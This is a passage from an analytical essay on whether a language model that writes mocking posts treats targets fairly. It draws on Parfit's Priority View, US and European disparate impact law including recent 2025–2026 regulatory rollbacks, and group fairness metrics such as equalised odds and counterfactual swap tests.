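Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the symmetric rule might have worse results than another rule without treating anyone unfairly.

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* separates the view that inequality is bad in itself from the view that it is unjust, which implies that somebody did wrong. Parfit imagines a world where half the people are at a well-being level of 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows the other exists. Even if you might think it would be better for everyone to be at 145, nobody has treated anybody unjustly, because nobody produced the gap or could have closed it.

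He then offers a reason for preferring 145 that doesn't involve equality. On what he calls the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares this to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody else were lower down. On this view, a loss to the shop assistant matters more because her life is going badly, and it would matter just as much if there were no senators.

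Parfit gives no formula for the Priority View, but one way to model it is to add up the square roots of people's well-being. Suppose the senator is at 100, the assistant is at 25, and a mocking post lowers each of them by 9 units. The senator's square root falls from 10 to about 9.54, and the assistant's falls from 5 to 4. The assistant's loss counts about 2.2 times as much, although the two losses are the same size. This is in addition to the greater harm that losing $2,000 does to someone with small savings. On the Priority View, then, a policy that harmed everybody equally still wouldn't be neutral between rich and poor.

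Calling the result unfair rather than merely worse makes a practical difference. Suppose a million users, each as well off as the senator, enjoy the joke about the assistant a tiny bit. If you add up gains and losses, the joke is worth writing once their enjoyment totals more than 9 units. With the square roots, it has to total about 20, or 0.00002 units each. Priority raises the total required, but enough slightly amused people can still reach it. If the joke is unfair to her, she has a complaint that a large audience can't so easily outweigh.

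This seems better described as unfair than as unlucky, because somebody chose the rule. If the developer could easily have prevented the assistant's loss but didn't, she can object to how it treated her as well as to the outcome. If the developer had no better option, the rule seems worse for her but not unfair.

### A film star and an unemployed man

Suppose a user asks for the same post about two people, calling each of them lazy and stupid. One is a rich film star with lawyers and 20 million followers. She belongs to a racial minority that many people stereotype as lazy. The other is an unemployed man from the racial majority who is overdrawn at the bank and has a job interview next week.

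The legal scholar Owen Fiss would worry about the star's group. In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), he proposed what *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* calls the group-disadvantaging principle, which holds that the US Constitution forbids laws that damage the status of disadvantaged groups. Fiss was writing about the state, but the idea applies naturally to a model that repeats a stereotype to millions of readers. Aleinikoff, in *First Class*, thinks Fiss captured something important about equality, but reports his critics' complaint that it is hard to tell from the theory which groups count. One of their examples is the poor, and the unemployed man has a claim under Fiss's principle if the poor count, but not otherwise.

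Some people reject this whole approach because they think we owe fairness to individuals. They can still take the group into account, however. A shop assistant from the star's group, whose manager laughs at the post, may have a better complaint about it than the star or the group as a whole. She is an individual, and the post makes the stereotype about her a little more respectable.

Deborah Hellman judges discrimination by what it expresses, and thinks it is wrong when it demeans people. Whether it does depends on the history behind the trait and on whether the person responsible has power over the target. On her account, an employee can't demean his employer in this way. An anonymous user has very little power over a film star, so the post may not demean her even though it draws on a demeaning stereotype. But Moreau argues that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her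 out of a study group, even though he has no more power than she does. If that is right, the user might be able to demean the star.

For neutral rules, Hellman argues instead that it can be wrong to compound an earlier injustice. If a group is poorly educated because the state once kept it out of good schools, an employer who selects by education adds to that injustice. A model that writes mockery for people who already hold an unjust stereotype may do something similar. This explains why a shop assistant from a stereotyped group has an extra complaint, but it gives less support to a complaint from someone whose poverty came from a failed business.

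Anderson would ask whether people can live together as equals. She argues that egalitarian movements fought against societies in which some people dominated, exploited and demeaned others, and that they cared about how much people owned largely for that reason. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) applies this argument to AI. A concern for distribution explains why it is wrong for a system to cost women money, but not why it is wrong for it to present them as inferior. The star's wealth doesn't stop people from looking down on her race, and the man depends on the goodwill of anyone who might hire him. On this account both have a complaint, and their complaints can't be compared on a common scale.

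The table sets out where each view departs from the argument, and what it probably implies for the two posts.

| View | Position on the argument | The two posts |
|---|---|---|
| Formal equality | Rejects premise 2 | Write both or neither |
| Dworkin | Accepts premise 2, so the result depends on premise 4 | Weigh both people's losses fully; the man's is probably larger |
| Eidelson | Accepts premise 2 only if the author discounted someone's interests | Depends on how the developer decided |
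| Fiss | Applies premise 2 to the status of groups | Protect the star's group first |
| Hellman | Accepts premise 2 where the harm compounds an injustice | Stronger case against the post about the star |
| Parfit's Priority View | Can accept all four premises without the conclusion | Protect the man first |
| Anderson | Doesn't need premise 3 | Both have a complaint, of different kinds |

Most of these views give some reason to refuse at least one of the posts, and a developer could satisfy nearly all of them by refusing both. The disagreement would matter much more if the model could protect only one of the two people, but that is almost never the case.

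### Preventing the worst harms or equalising them

If unequal harm is the problem, a developer could solve it by having the model write a far crueller post about the senator, so that she suffered as much as the worst-off shop assistant. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

In Parfit's example, anyone who thinks natural inequality is bad in itself has to admit that blinding everybody who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it wouldn't help the blind. Most egalitarians also value well-being, so they would agree that it would be terrible overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this isn't enough, because a moral theory shouldn't imply that blinding people would be good in any way. Larry Temkin disagrees in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, where he questions the assumption that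 nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. It seems bad, for instance, if the wicked live better than saints, even if making the wicked worse off would do nobody any good.

A developer needs to know whether it has a duty to equalise harm or a duty to prevent the worst harms. Suppose the mocking posts do as much harm as the theft posts did in the first example. Suppose also that the post about the senator does 6 units of good for users and the public, and each of the others does 2.

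| Policy | Harm to senator | Harm to assistant | Harm to assistant from stereotyped group | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all three | 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Write only about the senator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Write about the assistants just often enough to equalise expected harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Refuse all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write all three, but crueller until each target loses 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

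Writing only about the senator seems the best of these policies, but it leaves the harm unequal, because she loses something and the assistants lose nothing. If inequality itself were unfair, the developer would have a reason to correct it by occasionally writing a post about a shop assistant. The third policy does this, and for the targets it is levelling down. It also doesn't protect the assistants from the worst harm, because one time in fifteen the woman from the stereotyped group still loses the full 15 units.

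Refusing all three requests also achieves equality. The senator gains and no target loses, so this isn't levelling down among the targets, but users and the public do lose.

A duty to prevent the worst harms is also easier to carry out than a duty to equalise harm, which would require a developer to measure everyone's losses, even minor ones such as a senator's annoyance at a cartoon. To prevent the worst harms, the developer only has to recognise requests that could plausibly cause someone to lose her job, home or safety. The numbered argument also supports this duty better, because premise 4 is about reducing harm to the people who suffer most and doesn't require everyone to suffer equally.

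Equality between people still matters in some cases. When the model grades Mike's proof higher than Maria's identical one, the whole complaint is that their marks differ, and it would remain even if both marks were generous. Some harms also depend on comparison with others. If a model mocks only one religion, that religion's followers may feel that the company ranks them below everyone else, and they might be hurt less if the model mocked every religion in the same tone. If so, mocking every religion wouldn't be levelling down in Parfit's sense, because those followers would be better off.

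## Disparate impact: when a neutral rule has unequal effects

Since 1971, American courts have been deciding when the effects of a neutral rule make it unlawful. They distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. Disparate impact law resembles the moral argument about the shop assistant, but it also specifies who must prove what.

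### Duke Power's tests

Until 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, kept its Black employees in the labour department, where the top job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day the company began requiring new employees who wanted to work outside the labour department to pass two standard aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma.

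Duke Power's rule was the same for everybody, but in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that the company hadn't adopted the tests in order to discriminate, but still ruled unanimously for the workers. White employees hired before the requirements were doing the same jobs well without diplomas, and the company had never checked whether the tests predicted performance. Chief Justice Burger mentioned the fable in which a fox and a stork are offered milk in a dish that only the fox can drink from, and he thought Congress wanted a vessel that both could use.

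In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) quotes the Court's description of such requirements as "built-in headwinds". Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025.

Later rulings and a 1991 statute turned *Griggs* into a procedure:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
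2. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The employer has to prove the justification, so an employer that doesn't know whether its test works will lose. Burrows describes a case the EEOC settled in 2021 on behalf of women a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to driving trucks, and many of the women had already done the work successfully.

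The moral argument began with harm that the developer could foresee. Title VII doesn't require foresight, so an employer can lose a case even if it didn't expect the gap in its results.

### When the law asks about intent

The US Constitution sets a much looser standard. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect doesn't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection unless the government also intended to discriminate. Justice White worried that the opposite rule would put a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws in doubt, since many burden poor people more than rich ones.

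Knowing about an effect doesn't count as intending it. Massachusetts used to give military veterans priority for civil service jobs, at a time when over 98% of its veterans were men. The legislature must have known what this would do to women. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, because legislators had acted in spite of the effect on women and not because of it. By that standard, a developer who could predict how many people from a stereotyped group would lose their jobs would have done nothing wrong, so long as it wasn't trying to bring that about. (The Constitution restrains governments, not private AI companies, so this is only a comparison.)

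Congress can demand more than the Constitution does, which is why both standards exist. Which one applies often decides the case.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

In European law, the same idea is called indirect discrimination. In *Bilka* (1986), a West German department store gave part-time workers a pension only if they had also worked full-time for many years, and most of the part-timers were women. The European Court of Justice held that the store had to show that excluding part-timers was an appropriate and necessary way to meet a real business need. The UK's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires a rule with unequal effects to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

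Under both tests, the defendant has to address the possibility of a less harmful rule as part of justifying its own. American law leaves the worker to find the alternative. This difference could matter a great deal with AI, because the developer knows which other policies it tried and an outsider usually doesn't.

British claimants also don't have to explain why a rule hurts their group. The UK Supreme Court decided this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where the pass rate of ethnic minority civil servants on a promotion test was about 40% of the white pass rate and nobody knew why. A person harmed by a language model often wouldn't know the reason either.

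European judges have also taken stigma into account. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to stop tampering, and at eye level elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma complained. In 2015 the Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to consider how offensive and stigmatising the practice was, as well as how hard it made the meters to read.

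### The four-fifths rule

A claim of disparate impact needs a way to decide whether a gap is large enough to matter. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another pass a test. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the employer should expect to have to justify the test.

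The rule ignores sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, these rates mean that 12 and 9 people passed. That difference could easily be due to chance, and one more pass in the second group would raise the ratio to 0.83. With 2,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 60% and 50% also give a ratio of 0.83, but a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guidelines allow for both problems, and courts often look at statistical significance as well.

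Another weakness of the rule, which matters more for chatbots, is that the result depends on whether you count the people harmed or the people unharmed. Suppose a chatbot states falsehoods about 2% of one group's members and 10% of another's. The unharmed shares are 98% and 90%, and their ratio is 90/98, or about 0.92, which passes comfortably even though the second group is harmed at five times the rate of the first.

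The table compares this with two hiring tests and a real case. In each pair of rates, the worse-off group comes second.

| Case | Good outcomes | Ratio | Bad outcomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job test | 60% and 45% | 0.75, fails | 40% and 55% | 1.4 |
| Very selective job test | 10% and 7% | 0.70, fails | 90% and 93% | 1.03 |
| Missouri Pacific Railroad | 97.8% and 94.7% | 0.97, passes | 2.2% and 5.3% | 2.4 |
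| Chatbot falsehoods | 98% and 90% | 0.92, passes | 2% and 10% | 5 |

The Missouri Pacific Railroad refused to hire almost anyone with a criminal conviction. Buck Green, a Black applicant, had gone to prison for refusing to join the army. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), a federal appeals court noted that the policy excluded 53 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 22 of every 1,000 white ones, and found a disparate impact. The court was comparing rejection rates. The railroad would have passed the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted three years later, because that rule compares selection rates.

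Some algebra shows how lenient the rule is about rare harms. If a chatbot harms a share *a* of one group and a larger share *b* of another, it passes when (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) is at least 0.8, which means that

*b* ≤ 0.2 + 0.8*a*

If *a* is 2%, *b* can be as high as 21.6%. The chatbot could pass while lying about more than a fifth of one group, nearly eleven times the rate for the other.

For falsehoods, counting the people harmed seems clearly better. A job is a benefit that an employer hands out, so it makes sense to ask who gets one, but nobody thinks a chatbot gives people a benefit by not calling them criminals. The harm ratio can mislead too. Rates of one in a million and five in a million also differ fivefold, but the gap is four people in a million instead of eight in a hundred. A developer should probably look at both the ratio and the number of extra people harmed.

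The developer also has to decide whom to count in the denominator. Suppose users ask about only one in a thousand members of each group. If the developer counts every member, the shares harmed fall to 0.002% and 0.01%, and the spared ratio is almost exactly 1, even though the chatbot lies about the same people as before.

### The three steps applied to a chatbot

Suppose a model will write a savage post about anyone's poor job performance. In a year, it writes 900,000 such posts about private people from the ethnic majority, and 90 of those people lose their jobs. It also writes 100,000 about private people from a stereotyped minority, and 30 of those people lose their jobs.

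A critic would start with the unequal effect, since the harm is three times as common per post for the minority (3 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000). The two groups are nevertheless spared at nearly equal rates, with a ratio of 0.9998. The developer might again blame the managers who believed the stereotype, but Duke Power lost its case even though it hadn't run North Carolina's schools.

The developer then has to justify the policy. The closest equivalent to "job-related" is whether the policy serves a legitimate purpose of the chatbot, such as satire, criticism or letting users vent. This justification is good for posts about senators but weak for posts about waiters. *Griggs* also suggests that the developer should need evidence, so it couldn't just assert that users benefit from harsh attacks on waiters.

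If the justification succeeds, the critic can propose that the model decline savage posts about named private people at work. Suppose it recognises 80% of these requests in both groups. Then 18 people from the majority and 6 from the minority lose their jobs each year, 96 fewer in total than before. The dismissal rates still differ threefold, so a court that looked only at the ratio would have to say that the alternative hadn't reduced the disparity. That seems perverse, because 24 fewer people from the minority lose their jobs. If "less impact" means fewer people harmed, the critic has a good case, unless the developer can show that the model would also refuse many useful requests by mistake.

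The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model writes especially flattering posts about other members of the minority. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones, so Black candidates did better overall. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this overall result was not a defense against the claims of Black employees who had failed the test, because Title VII protects individuals.

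### Where the analogy breaks

In the United States, the doctrine mainly covers jobs, housing and credit. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes how the doctrine spread from *Griggs* to fair housing and equal credit laws. The doctrine applies fairly naturally to an AI system that scores CVs, and Burrows wants regulators to apply it to such systems. No comparable federal law covers a post that a model writes about somebody.

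The shop assistant also has no dealings with the developer, whereas Duke Power both set the rule and gave out the jobs. Her employer makes the decision that hurts her. If he fires her because of a racial stereotype, that is disparate treatment, and she can sue him. If his company automatically fires anyone accused online, she might have a disparate impact claim against the company. She has no claim against the developer under Title VII in either case. British law covers services to the public as well as jobs, which might help a user whose group gets a worse service, but the shop assistant isn't using the service.

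Finally, the doctrine doesn't protect some of the groups that matter here, such as shop assistants, poor people and people who aren't public figures. So the difference in harm between the senator and a shop assistant of the same race and sex isn't a disparate impact in law, however large it is. The unemployed man has no claim based on his poverty, while the rich film star belongs to a protected racial group. A rule that hurts poor people can count as having a disparate impact if it also hurts one race more than another, but only because of the racial gap.

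An American court would also have to consider free speech before telling a company which jokes its model may write, an issue that hiring tests rarely raise. So the doctrine is more useful to a developer for examining its own policy than for predicting what a court would do.

### The objection from *Ricci*

Many critics think the doctrine is self-defeating, because an employer that wants to avoid unequal results has to consider race, which the law against disparate treatment is supposed to prevent.

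*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the best-known example. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates, 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates passed. The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate and the Hispanic pass rate was 34%, both far below four-fifths. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit.

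Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had paid a neighbour to read the textbooks onto tape. He and 17 other firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four, holding that throwing out the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could have justified it only with strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. A bad ratio wasn't enough, since the exams seemed to be job-related.

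The Trump administration has taken this objection further. The White House's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) claims that the doctrine "all but requires" businesses to engage in racial balancing. The Department of Justice (2025) argued that organisations can't find out whether they are at risk without investigating the racial effects of what they do, and that this pushes them to use race to change the results.

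Defenders have several replies. Burrows points out that the law protects workers of every race and forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer can keep a test that measures what the job needs unless a less discriminatory one would do. The remedy can also be another rule that applies equally to everyone, as with Thomsen's assembly belts. Duke Power, for example, could drop the diploma requirement for everyone. And the 1991 statute that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race, so Congress evidently thought employers could be held liable for disparate impact without having to adjust scores by race.

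The *Ricci* majority said that an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test. New Haven went wrong by waiting for the results and then taking them away from people who had earned them.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. An employer who chooses between two neutral tests because one will produce more Black managers is still acting partly on race, and some judges may come to see this as disparate treatment too. But the objection is much stronger against some corrections than others. It applies to a model that withholds a joke it has drafted because the target is Black, when it would have written the same joke about a white person. It barely applies to a rule against viciously attacking private people at work, because applying that rule doesn't require knowing the target's race.

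The falsehood example is harder. Suppose checking sources more carefully for everyone cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% for the first group and from 10% to 3% for the second. The developer could shrink the remaining gap by checking claims about the second group twice. This treats the groups differently, but it takes nothing from the first group, whereas Ricci lost a promotion. If this is still objectionable, the developer could have the model check twice whenever it finds few reliable sources about a person, whatever their group. That rule would probably achieve most of the same reduction in the gap.

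### The American retreat

The executive order, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to make enforcing this liability a low priority and to start repealing regulations that impose it. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, it also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift orders already won on disparate impact grounds.

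The order exaggerates when it describes the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, because employers can defend any practice they can show to be job-related.

Agencies have since carried out much of the order. On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

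These repeals matter a lot because once an agency drops a Title VI rule of this kind, nobody else can enforce it. In a 2001 case about Alabama's policy of giving driving tests only in English, the Supreme Court decided that private people can't enforce such rules themselves.

*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported on 7 August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in no longer pursuing disparate impact claims in lending and consumer protection. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies take race into account.

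In employment, the dispute has been about the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. In the office's view, an employer need only show that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose", and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.

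Griggs would probably have lost under that standard. Duke Power said its aptitude tests would improve its workforce, which is a valid business purpose. The Supreme Court didn't rely on the company's motives, though the administration might argue that its history of segregation made them suspect. The administration's opinion doesn't bind courts, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called it a risk to employers.

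The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the withdrawal to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management had already removed the guidelines from the rules for federal staff on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

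In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, the issue in Buck Green's case (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). On 8 December it voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, said companies had misused the data to favour some groups over others. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that "erasing data won't erase discrimination". Without the reports, investigators will find it harder to spot unequal effects.

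None of this repeals Title VII. According to the National Law Review, the three-step procedure is in the statute, so workers and state agencies can still use it. Employers may even be worse off in one respect without the guidelines, which explained how to prove that a test was job-related.

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, defended the doctrine. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that a president can't rewrite laws passed by Congress, and in it the attorneys general promise to keep enforcing both state and federal law against unjustified disparate impacts. The executive order had already directed the US Attorney General to look for federal laws that override the states' own disparate impact rules, and for constitutional defects in those rules.

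## What fairness metrics count and what they leave out

Computer scientists have proposed dozens of formulas for checking whether an automated system treats groups fairly, most of them designed for systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. A chatbot also makes a yes-or-no decision when it writes or refuses to write a joke about somebody, so the formulas carry over fairly easily. Like the four-fifths rule, nearly all of them compare how often something happens to each group and leave out how much it hurts the people in it.

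### Equal output rates and equal error rates

Let *A* be the target's group, and let *D* be 1 if the model writes the joke and 0 if it refuses. Demographic parity requires the same output rate for every group:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

Demographic parity requires a model to fulfil the same share of requests about each group, regardless of what users asked for. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for jokes about each of two groups, and 500 of the requests about the first group are harmless but only 200 of those about the second are. A model that writes every harmless joke and refuses the rest makes no mistakes, yet it violates demographic parity because it fulfils 50% of the requests about the first group and 20% of those about the second.

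Equalised odds, which comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), avoids this problem. Let *Y* be 1 if the model ought to fulfil the request and 0 if it ought to refuse. The metric requires

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

The model then has to write the same share of the acceptable jokes about each group, and the share of unacceptable jokes it wrongly writes must also be the same for each group. A model that makes no mistakes always passes. The best-known failure is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, it misclassified 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk, according to figures quoted in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018).

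Somebody has to supply *Y*, though, and they may get it wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, even if people there break the law no more often than anyone else. With jokes, *Y* is a rater's opinion of which ones are acceptable. If the raters are more tolerant of jokes that mock one group, a model can share their bias and still satisfy the fairness metric.

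### From counterfactual fairness to the swap test

Kusner and colleagues' own proposal compares a person with herself. Would the decision have been the same if she had belonged to another group? For a person in group *a* with observed features *x*, they require

P(*D*(*a*) = *d* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*D*(*b*) = *d* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every decision *d* and every other group *b*. Here *D*(*b*) is the decision the system would have made if she had belonged to group *b*, including any effects that this would have had on her other features.

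"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers tend to like red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more likely than others to crash. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race without knowing anyone's race. This pricing isn't counterfactually fair, because changing a customer's race would change the probable colour of her car, and so her premium.

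Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how race affects everything else the system uses. People disagree about such models, and *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that nobody can generally validate the true one.

With text there is a shortcut, which is to change the words. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, build two prompts, *x* and *x*′, that name different groups and are otherwise identical. Two replies rarely match word for word, so they compare *H*(reply), which stands for a reply's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. A model passes this swap test if

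P(*H*(reply) = *h* | *x*) ≈ P(*H*(reply) = *h* | *x*′)

for every *h*. This is the definition of a symmetric policy, with "the same response" loosened to mean the same content and tone.

*H* has no general formula, so Demir and colleagues used scores from a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Their reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. To avoid this bias, they changed the group words in one answer and then scored both answers under the same prompt. Without a precaution like this, a swap test that uses an AI grader partly measures the grader's bias.

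Swapping group names also misses traits that act as proxies for group membership. If a user asks for a joke about people from a particular housing estate where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, the request contains no group name to swap.

### Swaps that shouldn't give the same answer

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues applied the swap test to software that detects toxic comments. The software gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They measured the problem by replacing each identity term in a comment with others from a list and averaging the changes in the score. On short non-toxic comments, the average change was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

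Garg and colleagues argue that fairness doesn't require equal scores every time a sentence's reference to one group is swapped for another. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight". Some stereotypes likewise attach to only one group, and some comments attack a group that is especially vulnerable. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and argue that scoring them equally could hurt the more vulnerable group.

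They had no automatic way to find such pairs, so they focused on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. They reasoned that if a comment is harmless as written, most swapped versions of it will be harmless too.

They then trained new versions of the software with a penalty for changing the score after a swap. With the largest penalty, the average change on non-toxic comments fell to 0.002, and overall accuracy barely changed. But this version missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20. So about a third of the newly missed comments were probably toxic because of the group they named.

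Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't solve this. The software still learned to treat identity terms as nearly interchangeable in toxic comments, where the average change fell from 0.241 to 0.029. It seems hard to teach a model that groups are interchangeable in harmless sentences but not in insults.

Exempting a pair also does not specify how much the two responses should differ. The exemption works best when a swap changes what a sentence means, but a false theft accusation means the same thing about a senator as about a shop assistant, and only the consequences differ. Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the group affects what a correct response requires, which is close to what tests of difference awareness measure. Their version has a similar gap, because two equally correct responses can do very different amounts of harm.

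### Equal rates with unequal harm

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) shows that the standard metrics are special cases of comparing how much groups gain or lose. To make this comparison, you give each possible result a number and average the numbers for each group. Demographic parity is the case in which every positive decision counts as 1 and every negative decision as 0, whoever it affects.

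*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that has severe side effects, helping patients who have the disease but harming those who don't. A metric that counts treatments scores both cases the same. Some tools let the user give different errors different weights. *OmniFair* (2021) allows one weight for wrongly labelling a defendant high risk and another for wrongly labelling a defendant low risk, but its example uses the same two weights for Black and white defendants. Baumann and colleagues mention in a footnote that each group could have its own numbers.

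Suppose 1,000 users ask a model to mock one group and 1,000 ask it to mock another. The model fulfils 10% of the requests about each group, which satisfies demographic parity, and so writes 100 jokes about each. If each joke does 1 unit of harm to the first group and 3 units to the second, the totals are 100 and 300. To bring the second total down to 100, the model would have to fulfil only about 3.3% of the requests about the second group, which would violate demographic parity.

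This is the same conflict as with the theft posts. If *n* is the number of requests about each group, *p* the share that the model fulfils, and *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ the harm per joke, equal harm at equal rates requires

*np*(*w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ) = 0

If the harms per joke differ and users make any requests at all, *p* has to be zero.

If each harmful response does three times as much harm to the second group as to the first, equal rates of harmful responses produce equal total harm when there are 3,000 requests about the first group and 1,000 about the second. But one news story could upset that balance by changing the number of requests. It also isn't obvious that totals are the right thing to compare. If the second group has three times as many members, 300 units of harm to it is the same amount per person as 100 units to the first.

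*A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Altman, Wood and Vayena, 2018) calls a decision unfair when members of disadvantaged groups bear a greater burden for its social benefits. By that standard, the gap between 100 and 300 could be unfair, but an auditor who sees only the rates would find nothing wrong. Rates are also becoming less informative because, according to *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), modern models almost never refuse ordinary requests for information or advice.

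### The older impossibility results

Fairness researchers already know of a different conflict, which *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved. Suppose a tool gives defendants risk scores between 0 and 1. There are 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and 500 of the first group and 200 of the second go on to reoffend. You might want the scores to be calibrated, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. In that case the scores in each group add up to the number of people who reoffend. You might also want people who don't reoffend to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and people who do to have the same average score, *y*. Then

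500*x* + 500*y* = 500

800*x* + 200*y* = 200

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the tool has to predict perfectly. If 500 people reoffended in each group, the two equations would be identical, and an imperfect tool could satisfy both.

That conflict therefore arises only when predictions are imperfect and rates of reoffending differ, but the conflict over jokes can arise without either condition. Suppose exactly 10% of the requests about each group are acceptable and the model identifies them perfectly. The harms are still 100 and 300, and better prediction can't reduce them because the model is already making no mistakes.

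It is also a much simpler result, since it only says that equal numbers of unequal things have unequal totals.

### What refusals cost

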